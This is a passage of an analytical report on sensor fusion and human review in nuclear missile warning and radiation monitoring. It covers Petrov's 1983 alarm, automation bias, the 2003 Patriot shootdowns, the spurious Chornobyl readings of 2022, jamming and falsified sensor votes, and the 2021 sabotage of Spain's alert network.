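The radars provided the independent evidence, but only after a delay, because even in a real attack the missiles would at first have been below the radars' horizon. A fusion program has to allow for this, as NET-VISA allows for stations that could not have detected an event. In a hypothetical example, the odds of an attack before any alarm are 1 to 100,000, and the satellite's report is 1,000 times as likely during an attack as otherwise, so the report raises the odds to 1 to 100. At first, the lack of radar detections leaves the odds unchanged because the radars would detect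 nothing either way. Once the missiles should be visible to radars that detect 95% of them, a continued lack of detections lowers the odds to about 1 to 2,000.

Automatic fusion could therefore have rejected the alarm, but hardly any sooner than people waiting for the same radars. A program trained only on satellite data might have accepted it, since the reflection needed an unusual alignment of sun, clouds and satellite that the training data would probably have lacked. A second satellite looking from a different angle would have been less likely to receive the reflection. Hayes (2026), in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16 “Missile Warning and NUDET Detection Operations”*, reports that the US theatre warning system, which covers shorter-range missiles aimed at forces and allies overseas, now requires such double coverage of an area before rating its coverage as fully capable.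 A second satellite does not replace radar, because both satellites rely on the same physics.

Petrov did not control any missiles. His job was to assess the satellite data and report to superiors, who would have had other information and their own decision to make. The common account gives him a larger role. The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015), for example, states that only a doubting officer stopped the Soviets from launching their missiles. In 2006, Russia's mission to the United Nations said that neither the Soviet Union nor the United States would have considered using nuclear weapons on the basis of a single system, and that a decision would have needed confirmation from radars, satellites and intelligence.

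That statement came from a government with an interest in appearing careful, and rules made in peacetime may not hold when leaders expect an attack. If Petrov had confirmed the warning, it would have reached them during one of the tensest years of the Cold War, with little time left to respond. His judgement probably reduced the danger, but the evidence does not show that a launch would have followed without it. Nor does it show that human judgement is reliable, since Petrov said he was almost guessing, and another officer with the same screen might have reported an attack.

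### Automation bias

Petrov distrusted his system partly because it was new. People who have worked with a usually reliable system tend to trust it too much, an error called automation bias. They accept its output without looking for contrary evidence, or even when they have such evidence. They may miss an event because the system did not report it, or follow an instruction that other instruments contradict.

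Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick measured both errors in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999). They gave 80 students a simulated flying task with gauges to watch. Half also had an automated aid that was usually right, and the researchers told them the gauges were always right. When the aid failed to report an event, the students using it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those who had only the gauges. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, the students followed it about 65% of the time, although the gauges contradicted it.

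In a follow-up study in 2000, the same group and a colleague found that two-person crews made both errors as often as people working alone. Warning participants about automation bias led them to follow fewer wrong instructions but did not reduce the number of events they missed. The officers in June 1980 had an advantage over these crews because their command posts had different displays and could compare them. If all four posts had shown the same fused verdict, comparing screens would not have revealed an error in it, and the officers would have been more like one large crew.

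Experience only partly protects people from following wrong automated advice. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 breast X-rays with suggestions that supposedly came from AI. Twelve of the suggestions were wrong. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80% of images correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%.

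Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested a task closer to air defence in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, with advice from either a human analyst or an AI system. People with the least knowledge of AI tended to distrust it, those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew more. The participants were members of the public answering a survey, so the result is weak evidence of how trained officers would act under pressure.

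No experiment has reproduced a nuclear warning, but the conditions of one could make automation bias worse. Falcone and colleagues point out that a warning program would correctly report "no attack" almost all the time, which could lead operators to overestimate its accuracy. A program that always answered "no attack" would have been right every time so far, even though it could never detect an attack.

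### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

US Patriot missile batteries made fatal errors in the 2003 Iraq war even though people supervised them. On 23 March, a battery shot down a British Tornado aircraft returning to Kuwait, killing both crew members. The battery's computer had classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars, and the aircraft did not answer the electronic query that identifies friendly planes. A British inquiry found that the computer's criteria for such missiles were too broad. It also found that the battery lacked the communications equipment to get a wider picture of the airspace, and that its crew had about a minute to decide.

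On 2 April, Patriot missiles brought down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, writes in *Army of None* (2018) that the operators saw what appeared to be a ballistic missile. Their commander ordered the launchers made ready but did not order them to fire. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired once the launchers were ready.

In a 2005 review, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that the army had trained operators to trust the software. It recommended giving operators more involvement and control. Patriot had engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles, apparently with success, and two friendly aircraft. The board noted that coalition aircraft had flown 41,000 sorties, which gave even a rare classification error many chances to occur. This base-rate problem arose even though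 a person was formally in control of each launch.

The operators in the Tornado case had to decide with almost no independent evidence, while the commander in the second case did not know that her order would lead to a launch. A rule requiring a human in the loop would not by itself solve either problem. The operators needed a second source, enough time to consult it and a system that waited for their decision.

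### AI in US missile warning

US officials want to use AI in nuclear command systems, but public sources describe plans more than working equipment. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, told the Senate in March 2025 that the command would use AI and machine learning to speed up human decisions. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026), a study for the Federation of American Scientists, quotes him as saying that there were opportunities to move towards adopting these tools. He also said that the command needed more data scientists, which suggests that much of the work was still ahead.

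Saltini and colleagues expect AI to combine warning data from many sensors, reduce false alarms and confirm threats faster. They base this partly on official priorities and, because much of the system is classified, partly on inference. They also mention work by OpenAI and Anthropic with the US nuclear weapons laboratories, but it covers research and risk testing, so it is weak evidence that AI is already assessing missile warnings. The current US system uses automated algorithms to characterise threats, but this kind of automation long predates modern machine learning.

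The first argument for AI is speed. Satellites and radars produce more data than people can examine in a few minutes. Software could compare the data at once, leaving more time for a decision. It might also recognise harmless causes of alarms that a tired officer would miss.

Human reviewers can also dismiss real attacks. On 7 December 1941, two US Army privates in Hawaii detected a large group of aircraft 137 miles away and found no fault in their radar. The officer who received their report assumed the planes were friendly bombers, and the attack on Pearl Harbor began within minutes. *Bolt Out of the Blue* warns that nuclear watch officers who consider a surprise attack unlikely may also look for harmless explanations. Software would not have this bias unless it learned it from training on millions of peacetime examples.

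The lack of real examples is the main argument against relying on such software. Test flights and space launches provide real rocket plumes, but nobody has data from a large nuclear attack. Falcone and colleagues note that developers would have to simulate one from intelligence about foreign missiles, so errors in the intelligence would become errors in the model. A program trained mainly on Russian and Chinese missiles might also misclassify a new North Korean one. Such weaknesses are hard to find in advance because the tests would use the same simulations.

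False alarms are easier to collect, but still too rare to provide the required proof. The 147 possible threats in 18 months amount to 98 a year, or 9,800 in a century. To keep false warnings to about one per century without human review, the software could wrongly accept only one in 10,000 possible threats. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 30,000 such cases without an error, or roughly 300 years of alarms at that rate. Developers could replay old recordings, but 30,000 variations on a few hundred events would not be independent tests.

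Attackers could also feed the system false data to hide real missiles or make it report ones that don't exist. Falcone and colleagues accept that machine learning would ease the pressure on operators, but propose changing how the president responds to a warning instead of changing the sensors. Under their "decide-under-attack" policy, the president could order a delayed strike and cancel it if the warning proved false. This would allow more time for evidence to arrive, although it relies on the cancellation order getting through.

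### How Chinese data fusion could hide the source

Fusion can also remove the independent check that settled the earlier alarms. Richter and Tom (2026), in *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, examine this risk in China, which has built large warning radars and infrared satellites and so has the equipment for dual phenomenology. But Chinese military researchers have published designs that combine measurements from several sensors into a single verdict on whether an object is a ballistic missile. If commanders receive only that verdict, they may be unable to tell which kind of sensor produced it.

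In an invented example, the program declares an attack when the combined likelihood ratio exceeds 10,000. A satellite detection has an estimated ratio of one million, but the radars, which should have detected 95% of missiles by now, have detected nothing. The combined ratio is 1,000,000 × 0.05, or 50,000, so the program declares an attack despite the contrary radar evidence. If the satellite detected an unfamiliar reflection and the correct ratio is 10, the combined ratio should be 0.5. A rule that requires detections from both sensors would have rejected the alarm without anyone needing to know the correct ratio.

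If all its probabilities were right, the fusion program would detect more attacks than the agreement rule at the same false alarm probability. The agreement rule, however, protects against a large error in one sensor's probabilities, which nobody can rule out without data from real attacks. A system could have some of both advantages if it displayed the separate satellite and radar verdicts beside the fused one and required agreement before declaring an attack.

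Richter and Tom think that China probably lacks a robust two-source requirement, but the rules are secret, so they lack high confidence. They rely on indirect evidence: Chinese military writing strongly emphasises fast reaction, and a 2018 analysis of 904 Chinese technical texts on AI found their writers mainly concerned with missed threats. Some Chinese analysts hope that AI will distinguish real from false alarms without slowing the response. Others recognise the danger. One expert, writing in a military newspaper, cited the false alarms of 1980 and 1983 to warn against automatic retaliation.

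Fusion research does not prove that commanders would act on a fused verdict alone. However, Richter and Tom found few signs of a two-source rule. The three signs they name are fused results having only an advisory role, separate algorithms assessing each type of sensor, and Chinese leaders discussing false alarms more openly.

### Promises about launch and rules about alarms

Governments have promised human control over the use of nuclear weapons, which is different from requiring a person to verify an alarm. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi both affirmed that humans should remain in control of nuclear decisions. Such a promise rules out a computer that launches missiles by itself, but it would still allow a president to base a decision on a fused warning that nobody had checked.

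The US commitment is broader. In a 2025 statement, Cotton promised to keep a human in the loop for every action critical to "informing and executing" the president's decisions to start or stop using nuclear weapons. "Informing" could include judging whether a warning is real. But the statement does not specify what evidence the person must see or how much time they must have, so a duty officer who pressed "confirm" on the system's fused assessment might satisfy it.

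US law is less specific about warnings. Section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025 states a policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards. As Hays quotes it, the policy covers how weapons work, how forces validate messages from command authorities, and the principle that people must take positive action to carry out a president's decision. Those messages are orders to the forces, and the quoted passage does not mention alarms from sensors or require two independent sources.

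A system can also keep people in the chain but leave them little to decide. The Soviet Union's Perimeter system, developed in the 1980s, could send launch orders through a few officers in a bunker under conditions such as nuclear explosions and lost contact with the leadership. The National Security Archive calls it semi-automatic. It is unclear how the system has changed since then.

Military instructions set out the rules for verifying alarms. Hayes analyses one from 2011, which later versions may have replaced. For attacks on North America, it uses dual phenomenology (confirmation by two different types of sensor) and states that false reports "can never be eliminated". For theatre warning, it allows more false reports so that warnings can be issued faster. Some satellites serve both systems, so the same infrared detection may be checked more strictly for North American warning than for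 theatre warning.

The instruction also requires "two action release" before a theatre missile report goes out in peacetime. This means that one operator must act twice, for example by pressing the release button a second time, not that two people must check the report. The requirement helps prevent an operator from sending a report by accident, but not from sending a mistaken one. In a crisis, the site commander may reduce it to a single action.

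## The Chornobyl radiation readings of 2022 and the effects of jamming

Officers rejected the false missile warnings of 1979 and 1980 by comparing them with data straight from the sensors. In February 2022, radiation monitors around the Chornobyl nuclear plant appeared to show a large rise just after Russian troops arrived. The readings were almost certainly false, but their cause remains unknown. Nobody is known to have compared them with the detectors' own records while those records still existed.

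The detectors cover the exclusion zone, about 2,600 square kilometres of Ukraine where the 1986 accident left radioactive caesium in the soil. Wood, Beresford and colleagues (2023) count 66 working detectors in *Chornobyl radiation spikes are not due to military vehicles disturbing soil*. Each runs on batteries, stores its measurements and sends them by radio to a base station in the town of Chornobyl, where a server passed them to a public map. A detector normally sends an hourly average, but it switches to a reading every two minutes when radiation exceeds a threshold set for its location.

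### Times, stations and values

Russian troops entered the zone at about 11:00 on 24 February and held the plant by 17:00. Reversemode's *What Really Happened in Chernobyl During the Beginning of the Russian Invasion* (2024) puts the first high readings at 20:40, ten minutes after Ukraine's nuclear regulator recorded its loss of control. Its author, the security researcher Ruben Santamarta, found 63 high readings from 42 stations in copies of the public data, with only 13 different times among them. Readings are in microsieverts per hour (µSv/h), the dose a person standing there would receive each hour.

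| Local time | High readings | Highest value (µSv/h) |
|---|---|---|
| 24 February, 20:40 | 7 | 8.8 |
| 21:50 | 10 | 65.5 |
| 22:20 | 9 | 8.6 |
| 23:05 to 00:20 (seven times) | 17 | 10.2 |
| 25 February, 09:20 | 10 | 60.5 |
| 10:40 | 9 | 93.0 |
| 10:50 | 1 | 32.3 |

The highest value came from a station at the plant that normally reads about 7.7 µSv/h. The largest relative rise was at Ladyzhychi, a village about 30 kilometres away, where the reading reached 576 times its usual level.

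Wood and colleagues count 39 stations with high readings, not 42. They used one website's copy of the data, and Santamarta found three more stations in a second copy, which probably explains the difference. The two accounts also differ on when the high readings began. Wood and colleagues give 12:30 on 24 February for a reading at Chapaievka that Santamarta lists with the same value at 23:30. If 12:30 is right, the high readings began before Russian troops held the plant, and the ten-minute coincidence has no significance.

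According to Wood and colleagues, 30 of the 39 stations with high readings went offline immediately after a high reading, and the other nine returned to normal within three hours and then went offline too. The 27 stations without high readings had all stopped by 01:00 on 25 February, so nobody knows what they would have shown later that morning. The public map stopped updating after 10:50. Between 28 February and 2 March, 55 stations came back with normal readings, but the network went offline again on 3 March. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) announced in June 2022 that dozens of detectors were transmitting again, but public readings resumed only in February 2023, from 26 stations.

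The IAEA had even less data, because its automatic feed from the zone stopped on 24 February while the public map was still updating. The regulator then reported values from six stations, the highest 9.46 µSv/h, and the IAEA judged the levels low. Three stations at the plant had shown more than 50 µSv/h the evening before.

### Soil disturbed by vehicles

On the morning of 25 February, the regulator attributed the high radiation readings to heavy military vehicles churning up contaminated soil (Interfax-Ukraine, *Excess radiation in Chornobyl zone*, 2022). News media and many scientists repeated this explanation.

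Dust raised by vehicles does not explain the higher readings, because most of the caesium is already in the top few centimetres of soil, and its gamma rays reach the detector whether the soil is on the ground or in the air. Wood and colleagues calculated an upper limit by assuming that vehicles lifted the top 3 centimetres of soil within 50 metres of a detector and kept all of it airborne for an hour, which is far more dust than a dust storm carries. The reading would rise to 2.2 times its normal level, or to three times for a detector on a concrete base. When the calculation included the gamma rays that the dust absorbs, there was no increase.

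The timing doesn't fit the dust explanation either. Santamarta notes that the station at Kopachi gave its high reading about 18 hours after a convoy passed nearby. In April 2020, the worst forest fires on record in the zone lifted radioactive caesium into the air and carried it as far as Kyiv, but the same detectors showed no abnormal readings. He also argues that damp roads would have kept the dust down, but Wood and colleagues found no recorded rain or snow since 20 February. Their calculation assumes dry soil and still rules out the dust explanation.

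A large amount of displaced caesium would also have stayed where it landed. An international mission led by the regulator surveyed the zone from June to December 2022, including places where detectors had shown high readings, and found no new contamination. Reversemode's *Ukraine's nuclear regulator confirms Chernobyl's post-invasion radiation spikes had an 'abnormal origin'* (2024) reports that the mission's paper called the soil theory "barely plausible". The regulator had therefore largely abandoned its first explanation.

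The survey is equally strong evidence against a leak from the plant. The wind is further evidence, because it blew at no more than 6.4 kilometres an hour and would have taken almost five hours to carry a radioactive cloud 30 kilometres. Readings at stations tens of kilometres apart rose in the same minute, while readings at some neighbouring stations did not rise at all.

### Radio interference

Wood and colleagues thought it unlikely that military radars or jammers had disturbed the detectors, because the affected stations formed no pattern on the map and monitoring networks elsewhere in Ukraine showed no similar readings despite nearby fighting. Ladyzhychi, which had the largest relative rise, lies on a minor road where the army had little reason to be.

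Wood and colleagues preferred another possibility, that military activity disrupted the base station's reception of the radio signals. An older network of 28 detectors connected by cable still served as a backup. The detector at Slavutych, a town east of the zone, showed no rise, as this explanation predicts. But a single normal station is weak evidence, and they could not find out which other cable detectors still worked.

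Disrupted reception would easily explain the missing data. The false values are harder to explain, because the radio link is digital and each message carries a checksum, an error check like the one NORAD added after its false alarms of 1980. If the checksum had 16 bits, it would miss about one corrupted message in 65,000, so 63 false readings would require about four million corrupted messages. Even if all 66 detectors had sent a reading every two minutes, they would have sent only about 28,000 between the first and last high readings. Interference could still have triggered a fault in the base station's processing, but nobody has described one that would produce these values.

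### Fabricated data

Santamarta concludes in Reversemode that someone or something probably inserted the high readings at the server. His best evidence is that the data repeatedly show groups of stations peaking in the same minute. By his account, the times in the data come from each detector's own clock, so for the readings to be real, ten distant stations would have had to register a peak in the same minute.

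Santamarta also compared the readings with those from a routine check in November 2020, when technicians exposed the detectors to a strong source. The detectors then began sending a reading every few minutes, as designed, and the public data include the whole sequence. In 2022, the station with the highest value exceeded its threshold at 21:50 and should have sent about 385 readings before the next one appeared at 10:40 the next morning, but none of them reached the public map. Santamarta infers that a program blocked the real readings and let through only the false ones, so the map kept displaying the last high value. A failed radio link could have caused the same gap, so this observation supports his theory only in combination with the shared times.

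A separate network inside the plant, run by a different operator, showed normal levels throughout, even at detectors close to those with high readings. This is strong evidence that the reported radiation was not there, but it does not show whether the high readings were fabricated or caused by interference, because either could have affected only one network.

The theory's main weakness is that nobody has examined the server. Officials said in April 2022 that it had disappeared, and one later told Zero Day (*Radiation Spikes at Chernobyl*, 2023) that Russian soldiers had mostly taken hard drives and left the other parts behind. Santamarta asked a malware specialist to search for a program that matched the monitoring software, but the specialist found none. Zero Day speculates that both Russia and Ukraine had access and a conceivable motive.

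A regular pattern also does not prove intent. In 1979, NORAD's screens showed an orderly Soviet attack because test data had reached the live display. Nobody has reported such a test at Chornobyl, but it can't be ruled out without access to the server.

The detectors' memories could have settled much of this. Each holds 12,800 records, about 17 months of hourly readings, before overwriting the oldest. If the high values were in the memories, the fault lay in the detectors. If they were missing, it lay later in the data chain. At the hourly rate, the February 2022 records would have lasted until about August 2023, so the 2022 survey mission could still have read them. Reversemode knows of no attempt to do so.

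It is therefore well established that the public data contained high readings that did not measure real radiation. Fabrication fits the readings' shared times better than interference does, but the evidence does not prove fabrication or show who would have been responsible.

An automatic system could have caused harm by acting on these readings. At certain dose rates, the IAEA calls for protecting the public "immediately and directly (without further assessment)". Santamarta notes that several readings fell within the 25 to 100 µSv/h range for reactor emergencies. A Finnish inspector told Zero Day that evacuation normally requires more than 100 µSv/h for over 48 hours, which two isolated readings could not have established. Human review had mixed results. Officials accepted a wrong explanation within hours, but nobody evacuated the area, and some specialists outside Ukraine doubted the readings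 from the start.

### What interference does to each component

Jamming is radio interference that blocks a sensor, a timing signal or a data link. Spoofing is sending a receiver a false signal that it accepts as real. Jamming usually leaves signs, such as a raised noise level or missing messages, but a successfully spoofed receiver indicates normal operation.

A radar has to detect a faint echo against noise. Because the signal spreads out on the way to the target and again on the way back, the echo weakens with the fourth power of distance. If interference makes the noise ten times stronger, the detection range falls to 10^(−1/4), or about 56%, of its usual value. Many radars automatically raise their detection threshold when noise increases, to limit false alarms. The operator's screen then stays clear and gives no sign of the lost range unless the radar also reports the noise level. False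 echoes can instead create tracks of objects that do not exist.

Passive radio sensors, such as the receiver that Sandia fused with its drone radars, detect transmissions from the target. The signal travels only one way and weakens with the square of distance, so the same tenfold noise cuts the range to about 32% of its original value. The receiver also detects nothing when a drone isn't transmitting, so an operator may mistake a signal masked by noise for the absence of a transmission.

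Satellite timing signals are very weak when they reach the ground, so receivers can easily lose them. A receiver that loses them falls back on its own clock. A quartz clock that is wrong by one part in a million drifts by about 0.09 seconds a day. This hardly matters to a network that matches passing cars, but receivers that locate a transmitter by comparing arrival times need far better clocks, since a radio wave travels 300 metres in a microsecond. A spoofed timing signal is more dangerous than a lost one, because the receiver adopts the wrong time instead of switching to its own clock.

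Interference on a data link delays or destroys messages. The damage depends on how the fusion centre treats a missing vote. The two-of-three rule from the earlier examples has a detection probability of about 0.993. If one link fails and the centre counts the missing vote as a no, both remaining sensors must detect the threat, and the probability falls to about 0.90. The centre could instead accept one vote out of two while the link is down, which would give a detection probability of about 0.998 but raise the false alarm probability to about 0.02.

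Radio waves don't affect gamma rays, but a detector's electronics count tiny electrical pulses, and a strong enough radio field could add false pulses or hide real ones. Metal housings and filters reduce this interference. The Chornobyl detectors also mark a reading as suspect when they register unusual simultaneous pulses, so the software can reject it. The public data did not include these marks, so it is unknown whether the readings of February 2022 carried them.

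### How a clock error separates two detections

Suppose a car carrying a weak source passes two roadside detectors 600 metres apart at 15 metres a second, reaching the second 40 seconds after the first. Neither signal is strong enough to trigger an alarm by itself, so the fusion software declares an alarm when one weak signal follows another by 30 to 50 seconds.

Now the second detector's clock falls 25 seconds behind. The car still passes it 40 seconds after the first detector, but the recorded gap is only 15 seconds. The software finds no match and declares no alarm. Both detectors have sensed the car and both messages have arrived, so neither detector reports a fault.

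The designer could tolerate this error by accepting any gap within 35 seconds of the expected 40. But if each detector produces six weak signals an hour from background alone, the original 20-second window gives about five accidental matches a day, and the wider 70-second window gives about 17. Tolerating a bad clock therefore means either accepting more false alarms or raising the threshold.

A better remedy is to check the clocks against harmless traffic. Medical patients and industrial gauges also pass both detectors, often with strong signals, and the recorded times between the two detectors should cluster around the usual driving time. If the cluster moves from 40 seconds to 15 in an afternoon, the clocks probably disagree. This check needs time to collect enough passes, so it would catch a persistent error but could miss one lasting only a few minutes.

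### How fusion can hide interference

One source of interference can make many sensors err together, as rain did in the earlier example. Suppose each Chornobyl station had a one-in-1,000 chance of a false high reading at any moment. If the stations erred independently, the chance of ten or more of the 66 doing so at once would be about 2 in 10¹⁹, so a fusion centre that assumed independence would treat the ten readings at 21:50 as overwhelming evidence of a release. But a single fault at the server could produce all ten, in which case the number of agreeing stations would not be evidence about the radiation.

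Interference can also make healthy sensors look mistaken. Suppose a site has a radar, a passive radio sensor and a camera, each with the usual detection probability of 0.95 and false alarm probability of 0.01. Interference blinds the first two, and the camera detects an intruder. If the centre counts the blinded sensors as voting no, the combined likelihood ratio is:

95 × (0.05 / 0.99)² ≈ 0.24

The fused evidence now counts against an intruder, even though the camera, the only working sensor, has detected one. If the centre knew that the other two sensors weren't working and left them out, the ratio would be 95. A guard with three separate displays might notice the camera's alarm, but a guard who sees only the fused result would not.

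A trained model can make the same mistake even if no one chose a rule that causes it. If radar was the most reliable input in the training data, the model learns to give it the most weight. Clean data contain no radar readings that are wrong but appear reliable, so the model does not learn to shift weight to the camera when this happens. It may then report high confidence in a conclusion based on a corrupted input.

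### Falsified votes

Computer scientists call a component "Byzantine" if it may send arbitrary false messages instead of just failing. The name comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), in which Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease asked how generals could agree on a plan when some were traitors. They proved that if nobody can verify who sent a message, agreement requires more than two-thirds of the generals to be loyal. Unforgeable signatures remove this limit. The result matters for decentralised sensor networks, in which neighbours exchange messages until they agree.

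A network with a fusion centre has a different limit. Stefano Marano, Vincenzo Matta and Lang Tong studied it in *Distributed Detection in the Presence of Byzantine Attacks* (2009). Suppose each sensor has a chance a of being compromised, and a compromised sensor reverses its vote. The chances of the centre receiving a yes are then:

with a threat: D′ = (1 − a) × D + a × (1 − D)

without one: F′ = (1 − a) × F + a × (1 − F)

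Subtracting the second from the first gives:

D′ − F′ = (1 − 2a) × (D − F)

When a is one half, the difference is zero, so a yes is equally likely with or without a threat. The votes then contain no information about the threat, however many sensors there are and whatever rule the centre uses.

| Share of sensors reversing votes | Chance of a yes, threat present | Chance of a yes, no threat | Likelihood ratio of a yes |
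|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.01 | 95 |
| 10% | 0.86 | 0.108 | 8.0 |
| 30% | 0.68 | 0.304 | 2.2 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |

A yes vote loses most of its weight long before half the sensors are compromised. With only 10% compromised, it has already lost over nine-tenths, because most yes votes cast when there is no threat now come from compromised sensors. Adding sensors can compensate at first, since many weak votes still add up.

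The one-half limit assumes that the sensors are identical, that they err and become compromised independently, and that each compromised sensor has access only to its own reading. If compromised sensors had access to the correct answer, the limit would fall to (D − F) / (1 + D − F), which is about 48% for these sensors and 37.5% for the poorer ones in the earlier example (D = 0.70, F = 0.10). Good sensors therefore tolerate slightly more falsification than poor ones.

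In practice, the centre can also use each sensor's past votes, so it doesn't have to judge from a single round with no idea which sensors are compromised. Because real threats are so rare, a sensor that reversed every vote would report a threat almost constantly, and staff would soon replace it. In a 2011 paper on shared radio frequencies, Ankit Rawat, Priyank Anand, Hao Chen and Pramod Varshney proposed a more general check, in which the centre counts how often each sensor disagrees with the fused decision and excludes those that disagree too often. This works only while the fused decision is usually right. It also gives little protection against a sensor that votes correctly for years and then fails during the one real threat, so the sensors themselves still need protection.

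At Chornobyl, the theory would apply to compromised detectors. But if someone altered the data at the server, that one compromise affected every vote, so counting honest detectors would not have helped.

### Tests of fusion on corrupted inputs

Recent experiments on fusion with bad inputs come mainly from research on self-driving cars, which combine cameras with lidar or radar. *Resilient Sensor Fusion under Adverse Sensor Failures via Multi-Modal Expert Fusion* (2025), by Konyul Park and colleagues, tests what happens when a camera or lidar drops out, loses part of its view or returns fewer measurements. Existing fusion models lost much of their accuracy because they had learned to depend on both inputs together. The new model has three separate decoders, one for the camera, one for lidar and one for both, and a router that assigns each possible object to one of them. It performed considerably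 better than earlier models when a sensor failed.

In *RobuRCDet* (2025), Jingtong Yue and colleagues combined noisy radar data with camera images. Their model corrects for errors in the radar points and adjusts how much it relies on radar and camera as conditions change. It too was more robust than the models they compared it with.

Neither experiment used nuclear detectors or tested an opponent who adapts to the system. Both tested faults and noise, and judged success by average accuracy over many common objects such as cars and pedestrians. A nuclear system needs a very low false alarm probability and has almost no real threats to average over. The results support training and testing fusion models with missing and corrupted channels, but they don't give a detection probability for a portal monitor or a plant perimeter under jamming.

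Developers already test nuclear detection systems by replaying recorded background with calculated threat signals added. A useful test of jamming could do the same while removing or corrupting one channel at a time. Testers would report the detection rate at a fixed false alarm probability for each damaged channel, and how often the system detected the damage.

### Defences

Authentication lets a receiver check who sent a message and whether anyone changed it. The sensor uses a secret key to calculate a short code from each message, and including a running number also reveals missing or repeated messages. It matters where the code is checked, because a check at the base station at Chornobyl would not have revealed data altered afterwards on the server. If each detector had signed its readings and the IAEA had checked the signatures, altered values would have failed the check. As with the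 nuclear test stations, a valid signature would not have ruled out a faulty measurement.

Older equipment may not support this. In 2017, SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerabilities Found in Radiation Monitors Used in Nuclear Power Plants* reported that researchers had found that several commercial monitors had design flaws that are hard to fix with a software update. Chornobyl used different models. Operators of equipment with such flaws have to rely more on protecting the surrounding network and comparing the equipment's data with other sources.

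A site with a good independent clock can detect a sudden false change in satellite time by comparing the two, then continue on the local clock. Slow changes are harder to catch because they resemble ordinary drift. The allowed difference between the clocks needs to be small enough that any undetected error is too small to affect matching.

Consistency checks would have been effective at Chornobyl. Software could have checked whether neighbouring stations also rose, whether the rise spread at the speed of the wind, and whether each detector had switched to two-minute reporting. One station went from 8.79 µSv/h to exactly its earlier normal value within 20 minutes, which is hard to reconcile with settling dust. But the software should not delete readings that fail these checks, because an explosion that destroyed a detector or its communications link could also cause one high reading followed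 by silence. It should pass them to a person as both a possible fault and a possible emergency.

Wood and colleagues recommend combining wired and wireless detectors, so that radio interference cannot affect them all. The operator of the Chornobyl network has since added another set of gamma detectors, according to *Radiation state of the exclusion zone of 2023*. A second network helps most when it has its own link, power supply and server, because a problem with a shared server can corrupt both networks' data. Operators should also copy the detectors' internal records soon after any unexplained reading, before new measurements overwrite them.

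Finally, a system can monitor radio noise, lost messages and disagreement between clocks, and raise a separate alarm when it detects interference. This reveals a failure that might otherwise go unnoticed, but someone still has to respond, and the cause may be faulty equipment or an ordinary transmitter. If a site has two harmless episodes a month and treats each as an attack, it will send out guards unnecessarily 24 times a year. If it ignores them and each lasts three hours, its detection will be weakened for 72 hours a year. A person can send a patrol or check a camera that doesn't depend on the affected link. A system without human verification needs a predetermined rule for responding to interference and a sensor that still works during it.

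## Monitoring stations cut off by sabotage, state decision and war

People could question the false readings at Chornobyl, but a station that stops transmitting leaves no reading to examine. Fusion software may treat such a station as if it had detected nothing unusual. Radiation monitors stopped transmitting in Spain in 2021 because of sabotage, in Russia in 2019 probably because of a state decision, and in Ukraine from 2022 because of war.

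### What a missing vote does

In the earlier two-of-three voting example, losing one sensor lowers detection or raises false alarms, depending on how the fusion centre counts the missing vote. Losing two has more extreme effects.

| Condition | Detection probability | False alarm probability |
|---|---|---|
| All three sensors working | 0.993 | 0.000298 |
| One lost, counted as "no alarm" | 0.9025 | 0.0001 |
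| One lost, counted as an alarm | 0.9975 | 0.0199 |
| Two lost, counted as "no alarm" | 0 | 0 |
| Two lost, counted as alarms | 1 | 1 |

If the centre counts two lost sensors as "no alarm", the third can detect every intruder without triggering an alarm, because an alarm needs two votes. This is a silent failure, a loss of detection that produces no alarm and no fault message. It also makes the staff's work easier, because false alarms fall by two-thirds when the first sensor fails and stop altogether when the second does.

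Counting one lost sensor as an alarm raises the false alarm probability about 67-fold. A system that makes one decision an hour would then produce about six false alarms in a 13-day outage, compared with 0.09 if all its sensors worked. With two sensors lost, the alarm would sound continuously, which would reveal the fault but not whether there was an intruder.

Detection also depends on whether the sensors fail independently. Suppose each of the three sensors is offline 5% of the time and the centre counts silence as "no alarm". If the outages are independent, average detection is about 97.3%. If all three sensors depend on one link that is down 5% of the time, average detection is about 94.3%, and it is zero whenever the link is down.

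### Sabotage in Spain

Spain's civil protection directorate runs the Radioactivity Alert Network, which measures gamma radiation and reports to a control centre in Madrid. In *Programas de vigilancia radiológica ambiental*, Martínez Vivas, Trinidad Ruiz and colleagues (2023) count 804 automatic stations, spread almost evenly over the country.

Between March and June 2021, attackers entered the control centre's computer system and disconnected more than 300 sensors over about two months. According to the police account in The Record's *Spanish police arrest two accused of hacking radioactivity alert system*, the two unnamed suspects had maintained the network for a contractor, and their knowledge of it helped them hide their part in the attack.

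The directorate alerted the police in June 2021, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Spanish Police Arrest Alleged Radioactive Monitoring Hackers*. Officers traced the attack to a public hospitality network in Madrid and arrested the two suspects about a year later, after searching two homes and a company. It is unclear how long the directorate took to notice the first losses. The network of 800 sensors lost 300 in two months, an average of five a day, and a few disconnected sensors could easily pass for routine faults in a network that size.

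The total is also a poor measure of what the network could still detect, because that depended on where the lost stations were. Spain covers about 506,000 square kilometres, so 804 evenly spaced stations would stand roughly 25 kilometres apart. If the attackers had removed 300 of them evenly, the spacing would have grown only to about 32 kilometres. Losing every station near one nuclear power plant would matter far more than losing the same number across the country, and the police said that detection fell even around nuclear power plants.

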